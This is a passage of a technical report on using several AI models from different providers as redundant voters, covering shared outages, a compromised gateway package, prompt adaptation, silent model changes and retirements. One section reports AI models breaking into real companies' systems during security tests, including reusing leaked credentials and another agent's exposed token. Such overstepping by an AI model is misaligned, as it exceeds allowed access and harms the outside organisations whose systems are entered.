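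*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives the company's account of the cause. Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, and a query that relied on the old permissions began to return duplicate rows. The output went into a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors and sends to all its machines every few minutes. The duplicates pushed the file over a limit of 200 entries, and the software that routes traffic crashed when it read the file. Serious failures began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were normal at 17:06.

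Three providers that were each down 1% of the time, independently of one another, would all be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If they all depended on Cloudflare, the worst part of this one outage would have taken down all three for about 360 times as long.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its routing software at the time because it was moving customers from an old one to a new one. Both versions read the same faulty file, so neither gave correct results, though they failed differently. The new version returned error messages. The old version kept working but gave every visitor a score that marks automated traffic, so customers who block such traffic would have turned away real people.

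Cloudflare's status page also went down during the outage, although it ran entirely on other companies' infrastructure. Some engineers suspected an attack on both Cloudflare and the status page. According to Prince, the timing was a coincidence, so failures that happen at the same time don't necessarily have a common cause.

### A compromised gateway package

A gateway gives a company one interface to many providers, so it often holds the access keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two altered versions of the widely used gateway LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code appears to have searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and the settings where programs often keep access keys, and to have sent what it found to a domain that did not belong to LiteLLM.

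Someone who stole a company's keys this way could use its accounts with every provider. In the table of risks above, this is a leak that needs only one fault, and each added provider adds another key that could be stolen. LiteLLM describes a theft of credentials and does not report any changes to the models' answers. But all questions and answers pass through the gateway, so a compromised gateway could in principle alter three votes as easily as one.

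Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected, because the image fixes the exact version of each package. Anyone who installed the latest version from PyPI during the attack could have received the malicious one, including people who had never chosen LiteLLM but used an agent framework or another tool that installed it for them. Two replicas in different harnesses can therefore share a package without the designer knowing.

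Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, before PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM asks anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check. A written follow-up from LiteLLM (2026) says the company and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00. It also reports that the company and an outside firm found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions.

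LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. The security of customers' keys for several AI providers therefore depended on the gateway, which in turn depended on the scanner. Choosing providers with nothing in common would not have removed this dependence. Keeping each provider's keys in a separate store would have limited the loss, as would fixing package versions until someone had examined the new release.

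### One testing partner and four AI developers

Replicas can also share the environment they run in. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests run with Irregular, an Israeli testing company. These cases are separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic made the first disclosure on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the machines connected. Anthropic found that models had entered real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, across three incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had been given the same false information and had also entered a real website. After Muse Spark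 1.1 broke into another company's service, a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the four disclosures to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real internet domain. When Google's case became public, an Irregular spokesperson said it was the same problem that had affected the other developers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, accepts this explanation and treats the events as substantially one problem at one supplier.

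The details support part of that explanation. All four developers' models had unintended internet access, so it is reasonable to call this a common-mode fault in the environment. The matching name explains fewer of the break-ins: one of Anthropic's three incidents, the OpenAI case and one of Gemini's three. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Gemini searched the web for the fictional company's name, found credentials in public repositories and used them to get into the other two companies' systems. Meta has not published enough to classify its case.

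Anthropic also says that its three incidents arose in three different scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with Irregular's account of a single one. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular has not published a total count.

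The models behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then dismissed the idea. An internal Anthropic model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and Google says Gemini stopped itself in each case. Mixing models might therefore have changed what happened after the shared fault, but Anthropic cautions that its incidents were not a controlled comparison.

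In a test that began in July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access but did not tell them how they could use it. It found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. In one of the two, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view. Agents from different developers can affect one another through the environment even when nobody has arranged for them to communicate.

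Irregular puts break-ins at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If three replicas each had a 1 in 10,000 chance independently, at least one would break in during about 3 tasks in 10,000, though all three would almost never do so in the same task. One member is enough to cause harm, as in the first row of the table of risks, so running more agents increases the danger. A vote on their final answers would come too late to prevent a harmful action. The designer would have to limit what each agent can reach, or require other members or a person to approve risky actions beforehand.

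## Integrating models that behave differently

A company that wants models from three developers to vote on its invoices needs software that sends each model the task in a form it accepts and turns the three replies into comparable answers. The part that handles one provider is called an adapter. A mistake in an adapter can distort the measurements a designer uses to choose which models to include, by making a good model look unreliable or two similar models look different.

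### One invoice sent to three providers

Suppose the company sends an invoice with instructions, a tool for looking up tax rates, and a request to reply with two labelled fields, the total and a yes-or-no verdict. The table lists what can differ between providers.

| Part of the exchange | What can differ | What can happen if the program ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Message roles | Where the instructions go, and how to label questions and tool results | The model takes an instruction for part of the invoice |
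| Tool calls | How the program describes the tool, and how the model asks to use it | The request never reaches the tool, and the model guesses the tax rate |
| Structured output | How strictly the model keeps to the requested fields | A right answer arrives in a form the program can't read |
| Context length and token counting | How much text fits, and how many tokens the same invoice takes | One member sees only the start of a long invoice |
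| Refusals and safety filters | What the model or provider declines, and how it signals this | The program counts a refusal as a "no" |
| Rate limits and errors | How many requests a minute are allowed, and which errors are worth retrying | A member drops out of the vote at busy times |
| Data-handling terms | How long the provider keeps data, where, and for what purposes | The company sends bank details to a provider that may not receive them |
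| Billing | The price of a token, and which tokens count | The company can't compare or cap its costs |

Some of these differences are small but can stop a request from working. In *PromptBridge*, a study of moving prompts between models, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that Llama 3 has a message role for tool calls, "ipython", that GPT models lack. They also could not set the temperature for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so they used the default and averaged several runs to reduce the randomness.

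Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, compare the interfaces of slightly older models. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, ranged from 128,000 tokens for Nemo to one million for Amazon's Nova Premier. Default temperatures ranged from 0.3 for Nova Premier to 1.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a program leaves the temperature unset, one model's answers may vary more from run to run than another's, and a designer could mistake this for a difference between the models themselves.

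A limit on reply length can also affect some members more than others. In the free-response science test described earlier, Chen first allowed 2,048 tokens per answer. Some models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. To avoid counting blank replies as wrong answers, Chen repeated those requests with limits of 8,192 and then 16,384 tokens. All 18 models then had usable answers to 79 of the 130 questions, up from 29.

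Refusals need similar care when the question has a yes-or-no answer. If a safety filter stops one member from answering about an invoice, that member has not voted, and recording the refusal as a "no" could hold up a correct payment. The program needs a separate code for a missing vote and a rule for what to do when only two members have answered.

Software can't resolve differences in providers' data-handling terms. If only one provider may receive bank details, the company has to remove them from what it sends to the other two. All three members can still check the total, but only one can check the account number, so that check has no redundancy.

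### What a gateway or a common protocol leaves to the designer

A gateway can translate one request format into each provider's own, retry failed requests and collect the charges in one account. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, similarly provides a common format for tools. A tool's maintainer writes one program, called a server, that describes the tool and returns its results in a standard form. Any application that supports the protocol can then use the tool. Connecting three harnesses to four tools would take 12 separate integrations without the protocol and seven with it, one for each harness and one for each tool.

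The application still has to pass the tool's description to each model in the format its provider requires. The protocol does not determine whether a model calls the tool when it should, or whether it detects a wrong result. A gateway likewise does not remove differences in how models interpret instructions, how much they write and what they refuse.

A gateway can hide important differences between models. If it drops a setting that one model doesn't support, such as the temperature, the request may still succeed, and the designer may not learn that the replica ran differently from the others. A gateway can also make costs harder to trace. Chen reached the 67 models through a gateway called OpenRouter and took the costs from its usage records, which Chen could not check against each provider's bill. Simultaneous runs disturbed the usage meter late in the project, so Chen gives the total of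 $560 as approximate.

### Why a prompt may work on one model and fail on another

Even if an adapter translates a prompt's format perfectly, another model may interpret the words differently or need more explanation. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) tested this by giving shortened prompts to six open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to turn short programming requests into logical formulas, and the original prompt included worked examples.

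For each model, an algorithm repeatedly deleted parts of the examples and kept a deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas. On average, it removed 65% of the characters. The researchers then ran each shortened prompt ten times on each of the other five models.

With the temperature at zero, the prompt shortened for gemma-2-9b-it worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. The one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b produced no valid output on any of the others. At a temperature of 0.5, the prompt shortened for Qwen was longer, about 97 tokens instead of 63, and it worked on all five other models with an average accuracy of 93.4%. The failure at zero therefore seems to come from what the algorithm deleted, and does not show that prompts written for Qwen are generally hard to reuse.

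The study covers a single task, and ordinary prompts contain much more redundant text than its prompts did. Still, it suggests that a company shortening a prompt to save tokens should test the short version on every model in the system, because one model may need a sentence that another doesn't. A model can also do better with another model's prompt. At temperature zero, Qwen-2.5-72b was right 90.8% of the time with its own shortened prompt and 100% of the time with those of three other models.

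A full-length prompt tuned for one model can help or harm others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned for Jev, a weaker model, improved all seven other models on chess puzzles, raising DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite brought the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse. A prompt's gain on the model it was tuned for is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on other models.

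*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the others, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Using a prompt tuned for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average compared with the model's ordinary prompt. When prompts tuned for model A worked well on model B, prompts tuned for B did not necessarily work well on A.

Prompts may transfer more easily between models of one family. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions developed on Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved the results of a smaller and a larger Gemini model, by 5 and 7.5 percentage points, though the study tested only one kind of puzzle. In *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues found that models of different sizes tend to prefer the same prompts, so a small model can help choose prompts for a larger one. If this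 holds generally, models from one family will often be the easiest to integrate, but a designer may want to avoid combining them because their errors tend to be more alike.

### One prompt for all members or one for each

A designer can give every member the same neutral prompt or tune a separate prompt for each. Wang and colleagues compared reusing a GPT-4o prompt on two other models with several ways of changing it. Three of these, MIPROv2, GEPA and their own MAP-RPE, search for a better prompt by trying versions and scoring the results. PromptBridge tunes prompts for GPT-4o and the other model on practice tasks, has GPT-5 describe how the two sets differ, and uses that description to adapt a new prompt. The table shows average accuracy on five programming benchmarks.

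| Prompt | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's prompt, unchanged | 63.5% | 65.1% |
| Tuned with MIPROv2 | 58.5% | 52.9% |
| Tuned with GEPA | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Tuned with MAP-RPE | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Translated with PromptBridge | 69.0% | 70.7% |

The better methods added about 3 to 6 points, but tuning with MIPROv2 lowered the average for both models. On one benchmark it cut o4-mini's accuracy from 79% to 16%, even though MIPROv2 had tuned the prompt on 50 questions from that benchmark. A designer who tuned prompts automatically without checking them could add a member that performs badly to the group.

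The comparison probably overstates the advantage over a neutral prompt, since the unchanged prompt came from GPT-4o. Some of the study's other figures should also be read with caution. Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.7% of the problems in one benchmark with a borrowed prompt and 79.5% with its own, but the borrowed prompt is GPT-5's in the text and GPT-4o's in a table that lists the same score. Translating the prompts gained little in a system of four cooperating agents. When only the planning agent moved to Llama, the translated prompt scored lower than the unchanged one, at 87.2% against 92.1%.

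Venkataraman and colleagues start their comparison from a standardised prompt, which is closer to neutral. Their models extracted attributes such as colour and screen size from an online shop's product listings. The score, F1, combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of available values that the model extracted. Adapting the text prompt to each model raised F1 by about 0.5 to 1.6 points. For the three Nova models, automatically adapted prompts also made each listing 4% to 19% more expensive to process.

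Small gains like these can still change how models compare. Nemo scored 0.8 points higher than Nova Lite with the standardised prompt, but the gap was only 0.1 points, within the margin of error, with prompts that people had adapted to each model. A designer who tested the models with only the standardised prompt would have wrongly attributed most of the 0.8-point gap to the models themselves.

Testing candidates with both a neutral prompt and a tuned one is therefore useful, because errors that disappear after tuning came from the mismatch between model and prompt. These studies measured the quality of each model's answers but did not examine whether tuning makes members fail on different inputs.

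Retuning a prompt for a new model can also remove instructions that were working. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, moved tuned prompts from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, both now old models. The tuned prompts, reused unchanged, beat default ones by 1 to 3 points. On one task, 15 more rounds of tuning based only on errors lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 92.3%. The researchers' own method, which also uses correct answers to identify which instructions to keep, reached 98.0%.

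Venkataraman and colleagues protect the working instructions by dividing a prompt into parts. They keep the task definition unchanged and adapt only the output rules and the provider-specific formatting. In the invoice example, this would let the company change a tax rule in one place instead of editing a separate prompt for every member, but any mistake in the shared part would affect every member.

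Models do not always need much adaptation. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found similar baseline compliance rates of 93.8% for GLM, 94.5% for DeepSeek and 97.1% for Gemma. But if their failures were independent, at least one of the three would break instructions in about 14% of cases, which the adapters would still have to handle.

### Errors in reading the answers

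An integration error can also arise after a model has answered correctly. Chen's original first-letter rule would count a reply that began "A close look at the invoice shows that D is right" as A. With that rule, one model's measured accuracy was off by 26 percentage points.

An error of this size would make a vote much less accurate. Suppose three members check invoices and each is wrong on 10%, independently of the others. If the reading program makes one of them appear wrong on 36%, the majority's error rate rises from 2.8% to 7.5%. The designer might then replace that model or give its vote less weight, even though the reading program caused the extra errors.

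The error would also distort the measured correlation. In the earlier example with shared failures, two members are each wrong on 10% of invoices and both wrong on 5.26%, so ρ is 0.47. If the program randomly misreads enough of one member's right answers that the member appears wrong on 36% of invoices, ρ falls to about 0.21. The two models then look much less alike than they are, and a designer searching for diversity might choose the misread model for that reason.

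A reading error that affects all members on the same questions has the opposite effect. For example, a program might misread any amount that uses a comma as the decimal mark. If two members each make independent errors on 10% of invoices, and the program's misreadings make both wrong on a random 5%, ρ rises from 0 to about 0.31. Adding more models cannot bring the all-wrong rate below 5%.

The simplest way to find such errors is for a person to read some of each member's answers that the program marked wrong. If the program marks a member wrong on 36% of questions but the member is really wrong on 10%, about seven in ten of those marks are mistakes, and reading ten of the marked answers would almost certainly reveal the problem. Finding less frequent mistakes takes a larger sample. The program should also count each member's blank, refused and unreadable replies, since a high count for one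 member often indicates a fault in its adapter.

Another test is to write a second reading program and look at every answer on which the two disagree. This is cheap if the company keeps the original replies. Chen corrected the grades by running a new program on stored replies, without paying for new model calls.

A designer can test the adapters by connecting the same model through two of them and comparing the answers. These should differ no more often than the answers from two runs through a single adapter. If they differ more often, the extra disagreement comes from the integration, and it would have looked like useful diversity if each adapter had been connected to a different model.

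### How the work grows with the group

Each new member needs an adapter, a set of tests and possibly its own version of every prompt. The number of comparisons between members grows faster than the number of members, because N members form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The table shows the totals for a company that uses the group for four tasks.

| Members | Adapters | Sets of tests | Separately tuned prompts | Pairs of members |
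|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 45 |

The number of pairs matters less if members only vote, because each adapter converts answers to the same format and needs testing only against that format. A program can also compare the errors of every pair using stored answers. More testing is needed when members read each other's work, because model A may handle B's text well while B handles A's badly. Testing each direction separately takes N(N − 1) checks for N members, or 20 for five.

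Davari and colleagues provide one of the few direct measurements of how much computation it takes to adapt prompts. Their method used an average of 2,825 to 9,049 model calls, depending on the task, to move a single prompt to GPT-4o. At those rates, tuning the 20 prompts in the table would take roughly 57,000 to 181,000 calls, and any major change to a task could require repeating part of that work.

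Engineering time is harder to estimate. Venkataraman and colleagues at Amazon report that automatic prompt translation reduced manual iteration by 97% and matched prompts adapted by experts. Most of their runs settled on a prompt within 8 to 13 trials. These figures come from Amazon's own project and cover only prompts. Adapters, tests and contracts also take time, and the evidence on how much comes mainly from case reports. A company should therefore record the hours it spends on its second provider before deciding on a third.

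### Sharing a layer or keeping members separate

A common layer reduces this work because engineers write the conversion, retry and parsing code only once. But every member then depends on that layer, which creates the risk of outages and theft described in the previous section. An ordinary programming mistake in the layer can also affect every member. If the code that prepares invoices turns the European amount 1.250, meaning 1,250, into 1.25, all three members receive the wrong figure and may agree on a wrong total.

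Suppose any piece of integration code has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault. If all three members share one layer, there is a 5% chance that a fault affects all of them. With three separate adapters whose faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault rises to 14.3%, but the chance that faults affect two or more members, enough to decide a vote, is only 0.7%. The actual benefit is probably smaller, because programmers who work separately can make the same mistake, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

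A company can share the code for billing and retries but write separate code for each model to prepare the invoice and read the reply, because a fault in those steps can change the answer without causing an obvious failure. If that is too expensive, the company can connect only one model directly to its provider, with its own conversion code. The other models would probably outvote that one when the code they share corrupts an amount, so the company would need to send any case where it disagrees to a clerk.

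## Drift and replacement of the models over time

Integration work continues after a group starts running, because providers keep changing and retiring models. The company with the invoices, for example, may have weighted the votes of the models in its group and decided which cases go to a clerk. Those settings suit the models it tested, but within a year it may be running different models. Engineers call it drift when a model's behaviour changes but its name stays the same, or when the models in a group become more or less alike. The table lists four changes to watch for.

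| Change | Example | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider alters a model behind the same name | More training, or new hidden instructions | Repeat the same questions and compare the replies over time |
| The provider withdraws a named version | Requests fail after an announced date | Read the provider's retirement notices |
| A host serves a different or compressed model | A cheaper version answers at busy times | Compare the host's replies with those of a copy from a trusted source |
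| The members become more alike | A replacement makes the same mistakes as another member | Count joint failures on questions with known answers |

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Many providers let customers request a fixed version of a model, and customers assume it stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that customers have no practical way to check. A provider can retrain the model, move it to other hardware, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Three times in 2025, Grok users on the social network X received a version with a modified system prompt. The company behind Grok blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

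Chauvin and colleagues test whether a model has changed by monitoring the probabilities it computes for its next token. Their program sends the letter "x", asks for a one-token reply and records the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because providers process many customers' requests together. The program therefore averages several readings from each of two periods and measures the difference between the averages. It then shuffles the readings between the periods many times, recalculating the difference each time. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the original one, the model has probably changed.

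They tested this on 290 altered copies of five small open models, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Their method, which uses probabilities, scored 0.915. Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions, an approach similar to that of a 2023 study of ChatGPT's changing behaviour, scored 0.878 but was much less sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one sixteenth of a model's weights, while the probabilities revealed the removal of about one in a thousand.

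At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour would cost $0.14 a year with the new method and $332 with the algebra questions. Asking the questions once a day would cost about $14 a year. A company may still prefer the questions because, unlike the probabilities after an "x", they show whether the model's answers have become worse.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 probable changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. At the six providers with the highest rates, an endpoint changed 0.8 to 2.2 times a year. These rates may not apply elsewhere, since the method only works on endpoints that return the model's output probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did so. The method also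 can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the changes may have been harmless.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes change detection as a balance between missed changes, false alarms and cost. A company that tests each of four members once a day and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per test would get about 73 false alarms a year. Lowering that chance to 0.1% would reduce them to one or two a year, but the company would miss more real changes.

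### When a host serves another model

Several hosts may sell access to the same open model, and a dishonest one could save money by serving something cheaper. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a host could use a quantized version, which stores each weight less precisely, or send only some requests to another model. The host could also recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the real model, so a company should test with questions that look like its ordinary work.

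Diverting only a few requests makes detection expensive. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of test prompts needed as

ln(1/δ) / (εq),

where ε is the share of requests the host diverts, q is the chance that a diverted reply looks suspicious, and δ is the acceptable chance of seeing no suspicious reply at all. If a host diverts 10% of requests and one diverted reply in five looks suspicious, a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 150 prompts. It takes more if genuine replies sometimes look suspicious too. When the study compressed a small Qwen model from 16 to 4 bits per weight, its success in detecting this depended on the test prompt.

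An unusual reply does not prove that a host is dishonest. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts choose their own temperature, default instructions and limits on word choice, usually without documenting them. The company needs to retest the member either way, because the earlier measurements may no longer apply.

Substitution can also remove diversity. If a host diverted requests for two of three members to one cheap model at busy times, those two would become copies and could outvote the third. How often hosts substitute models is unclear.

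### A group of four and its retirement dates

Suppose each provider forces one migration a year. A company with four providers then migrates about every three months. If each migration takes six weeks and none overlap, one of its models is in transition for 24 weeks of the year.

Each replacement affects the whole group. The new model may agree with the majority where the old one dissented, or dissent where the old one agreed. If the new model is right 95% of the time and the old one was right 90% of the time, its weight in a weighted vote should rise from 2.20 to 2.94. A rule that sends low-confidence answers to a clerk may need a new threshold, because the new model may express confidence differently. Three of the six pairwise correlations among the four models involve the new one, and the rate at which all four are wrong together depends on every model in the group. After a year, all the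 original models have been replaced, so the original measurements no longer apply.

In return, the company seldom has to replace everything at once. Three members can keep working while it replaces the fourth. If the four retirement dates were independent and equally likely to fall in any month, the chance of all four falling in the same month would be only 0.06%.

Retirement dates can cluster, though. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a list compiled from the providers' own pages, gives tentative retirement dates of 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1 December for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 December for GPT-5. On those dates, a group of these three would lose every member within 12 days. The Claude and GPT version names contain dates from August and September 2025, so a company choosing strong new models that autumn could easily have picked all three. Choosing models of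 different ages would spread out the retirement dates, but the older ones might be less accurate.

Providers also differ in how they handle requests after a model's retirement date. Requests for GPT-5 fail, so the company notices that a vote is missing. According to TecAdmin, Google redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models, so votes keep arriving, but from a model that the company may never have tested. If another member of the group already used that model, the group would have two copies of it.

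A replacement may also need new settings. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) notes that the newer models reject some of the reasoning-length settings that GPT-5 accepted. The recommended successor to GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per input token. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further for their own use) stop working on the same day as the original.

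A provider can also remove a model from its app but keep offering it to programs. OpenAI's models page listed GPT-5.5 for retirement from ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but not from the API, which programs use. At the start of December, TecAdmin found no shutdown date for GPT-5.5 in the API. A company whose software used GPT-5.5 through the API could therefore keep its replica, but its staff could no longer reproduce the replica's answers in ChatGPT.

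### OpenAI and Cursor

A customer can also lose access to a model that its developer still sells. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool SpaceX had just bought, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The 76 days' notice was the most the contract allowed, compared with the six months OpenAI had given for GPT-5.

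Cursor had other suppliers. Its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Customers could also use their own OpenAI access keys, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed features where the keys would not work, including background agents. A replica running an OpenAI model as a background agent would therefore have stopped, even though OpenAI still sold the model.

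In the end, OpenAI did not cut off access. It extended the arrangement on 12 November without setting a new deadline, and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the agreement makes GPT-6 models available in the tool, now called Grok Build, with stronger protections on how customers use them. Customers who had prepared a replacement did not need it, but they could not have known that in the autumn.

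### Replacing a model at Verint

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration at Verint, a company with more than a dozen products that use language models. One product answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement. The paper reports that such migrations happen roughly every 12 months and affect every product built on the retiring model.

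The team began with 11 models that had passed the company's checks on matters such as privacy, bias, licensing and cost. Two open models from OpenAI did not follow the required output format. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples to its prompt. The team then tested the remaining models on 51 internal questions and 200 from the public HotpotQA set. It compared these models with Claude 3 Haiku on correctness, speed, style and how often they answered "I don't know".

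An AI judge graded most of the answers, but the team tested its reliability first. Three people graded 146 answers by hand, agreeing on rules for doubtful cases as they went, and the team compared five automatic measures with these grades. The best measure accepted about 90% of right answers. It also accepted an estimated 38% of wrong answers to the internal questions and 10% of those on HotpotQA, but these estimates are based on only 14 and 8 wrong answers, respectively. A widely used measure of whether an answer is faithful to its sources accepted 75% to 90% of wrong answers. The team dropped a third set of questions because it produced too few wrong answers to test the measures.

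The comparison between models accounted for the judge's error rates. The table shows how much more often each model was right than Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points with 90% intervals.

| Model | Internal questions | HotpotQA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Passed, but expensive and missing from some regions |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Chosen as the main model |
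| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Chosen for processing files |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) | Rejected |

The real differences between the models may be larger, because the calculation pulls all their scores towards the same value. It assumes that, before the judge's verdict, every answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, whichever model wrote it.

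The team also tried five adapted prompts for Nova 2 Lite, and none clearly beat the old one on both sets of questions. One automatically tuned prompt gained 8 points on the internal questions but raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2.1% to 7.5%, and it did not help on HotpotQA.

Verint replaced one model with two because Qwen3-32B was available in every region but could not process files. Each of the two will presumably have its own retirement date. The tests were only in English, although the service supports several languages.

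Members with learned settings can take more work to replace. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied soft prompts, strings of numbers that a system learns for each user and that work only with the model they were trained on. Retraining the prompts for a new model took 24 hours in one test. Training a small converter on 2,000 users took about half an hour.

### Members that become more alike

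Casey and colleagues compared each candidate with the model it would replace. When that model is part of a group, the designer also has to compare the candidate with the remaining members. In the earlier test on 1,000 invoices, model A was wrong on 80, C on 120, and both on 25. Suppose C's provider retires it and the company switches to D. D is wrong on only 70 invoices, but A is also wrong on 55 of them.

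D does better than C in its own test, but the mistakes that neither member catches rise from 25 to 55, and ρ rises from 0.17 to 0.71. Disagreements between the two members fall from 150 to 40, so the clerk has less to do, and the company might think the change improved the system.

This could become common, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more errors. Chen presents an extrapolation in which the correlation keeps rising towards 1 as models improve, and the benefit of combining them shrinks. Kim and colleagues compared many models with one another and did not follow one group through successive upgrades, so their results don't show whether a particular group will converge, or how quickly.

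A small test may miss the change. With 200 invoices instead of 1,000, the same rise would be from 5 joint failures to 11, which could easily happen by chance.

### A maintenance routine

These cases suggest a routine, though it rests on reasoning more than on trials of the whole procedure.

1. Request a fixed version of each model where the provider offers one, and save the version name and settings with every answer. This prevents unplanned upgrades, but it does not stop retirements or rule out silent changes.
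2. Run the same set of graded questions on every member at regular intervals. Keep these questions out of prompt tuning, because a prompt tuned on them will score too well. If a tax rate changes, correct the answer key and regrade the saved answers.
3. After any change, recompute each member's error rate, the joint failures and the all-wrong rate, and then reset the weights and thresholds. If only one of four members has changed, a set of 1,000 questions needs 1,000 new calls, because the company can reuse the other members' saved answers.
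4. Replace one member at a time. Let the new model answer real invoices for a few weeks without counting its vote, then let it vote on a small share of them. Keep the old model available until its retirement date in case the new one fails.
5. Keep the old model's answers, within the limits of data-protection rules. Once the provider has withdrawn a model, the company may have no way to run it again. If the old and new models each make 100 mistakes but share only 40, the new one gets 60 invoices wrong that the old one got right, which the totals would hide.

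### The value of being able to switch

Rapid change is also a reason to have several providers, because a company can then adopt whichever new model is best. In an appendix, Chen treats this as an option in the financial sense, a right that the holder can ignore when it is not worth using. Suppose the gap in quality between a new release and the company's current model follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation η. The company adopts the release only if it is better, so the average gain per release is

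μΦ(μ/η) + ηφ(μ/η),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution function and φ is the matching density. If new releases are no better on average than the current model but vary by 5 percentage points, the average gain is 2 points. If they are 5 points worse on average, it is still 0.4 points, because a few turn out better. The option is worth more when releases are frequent and vary widely.

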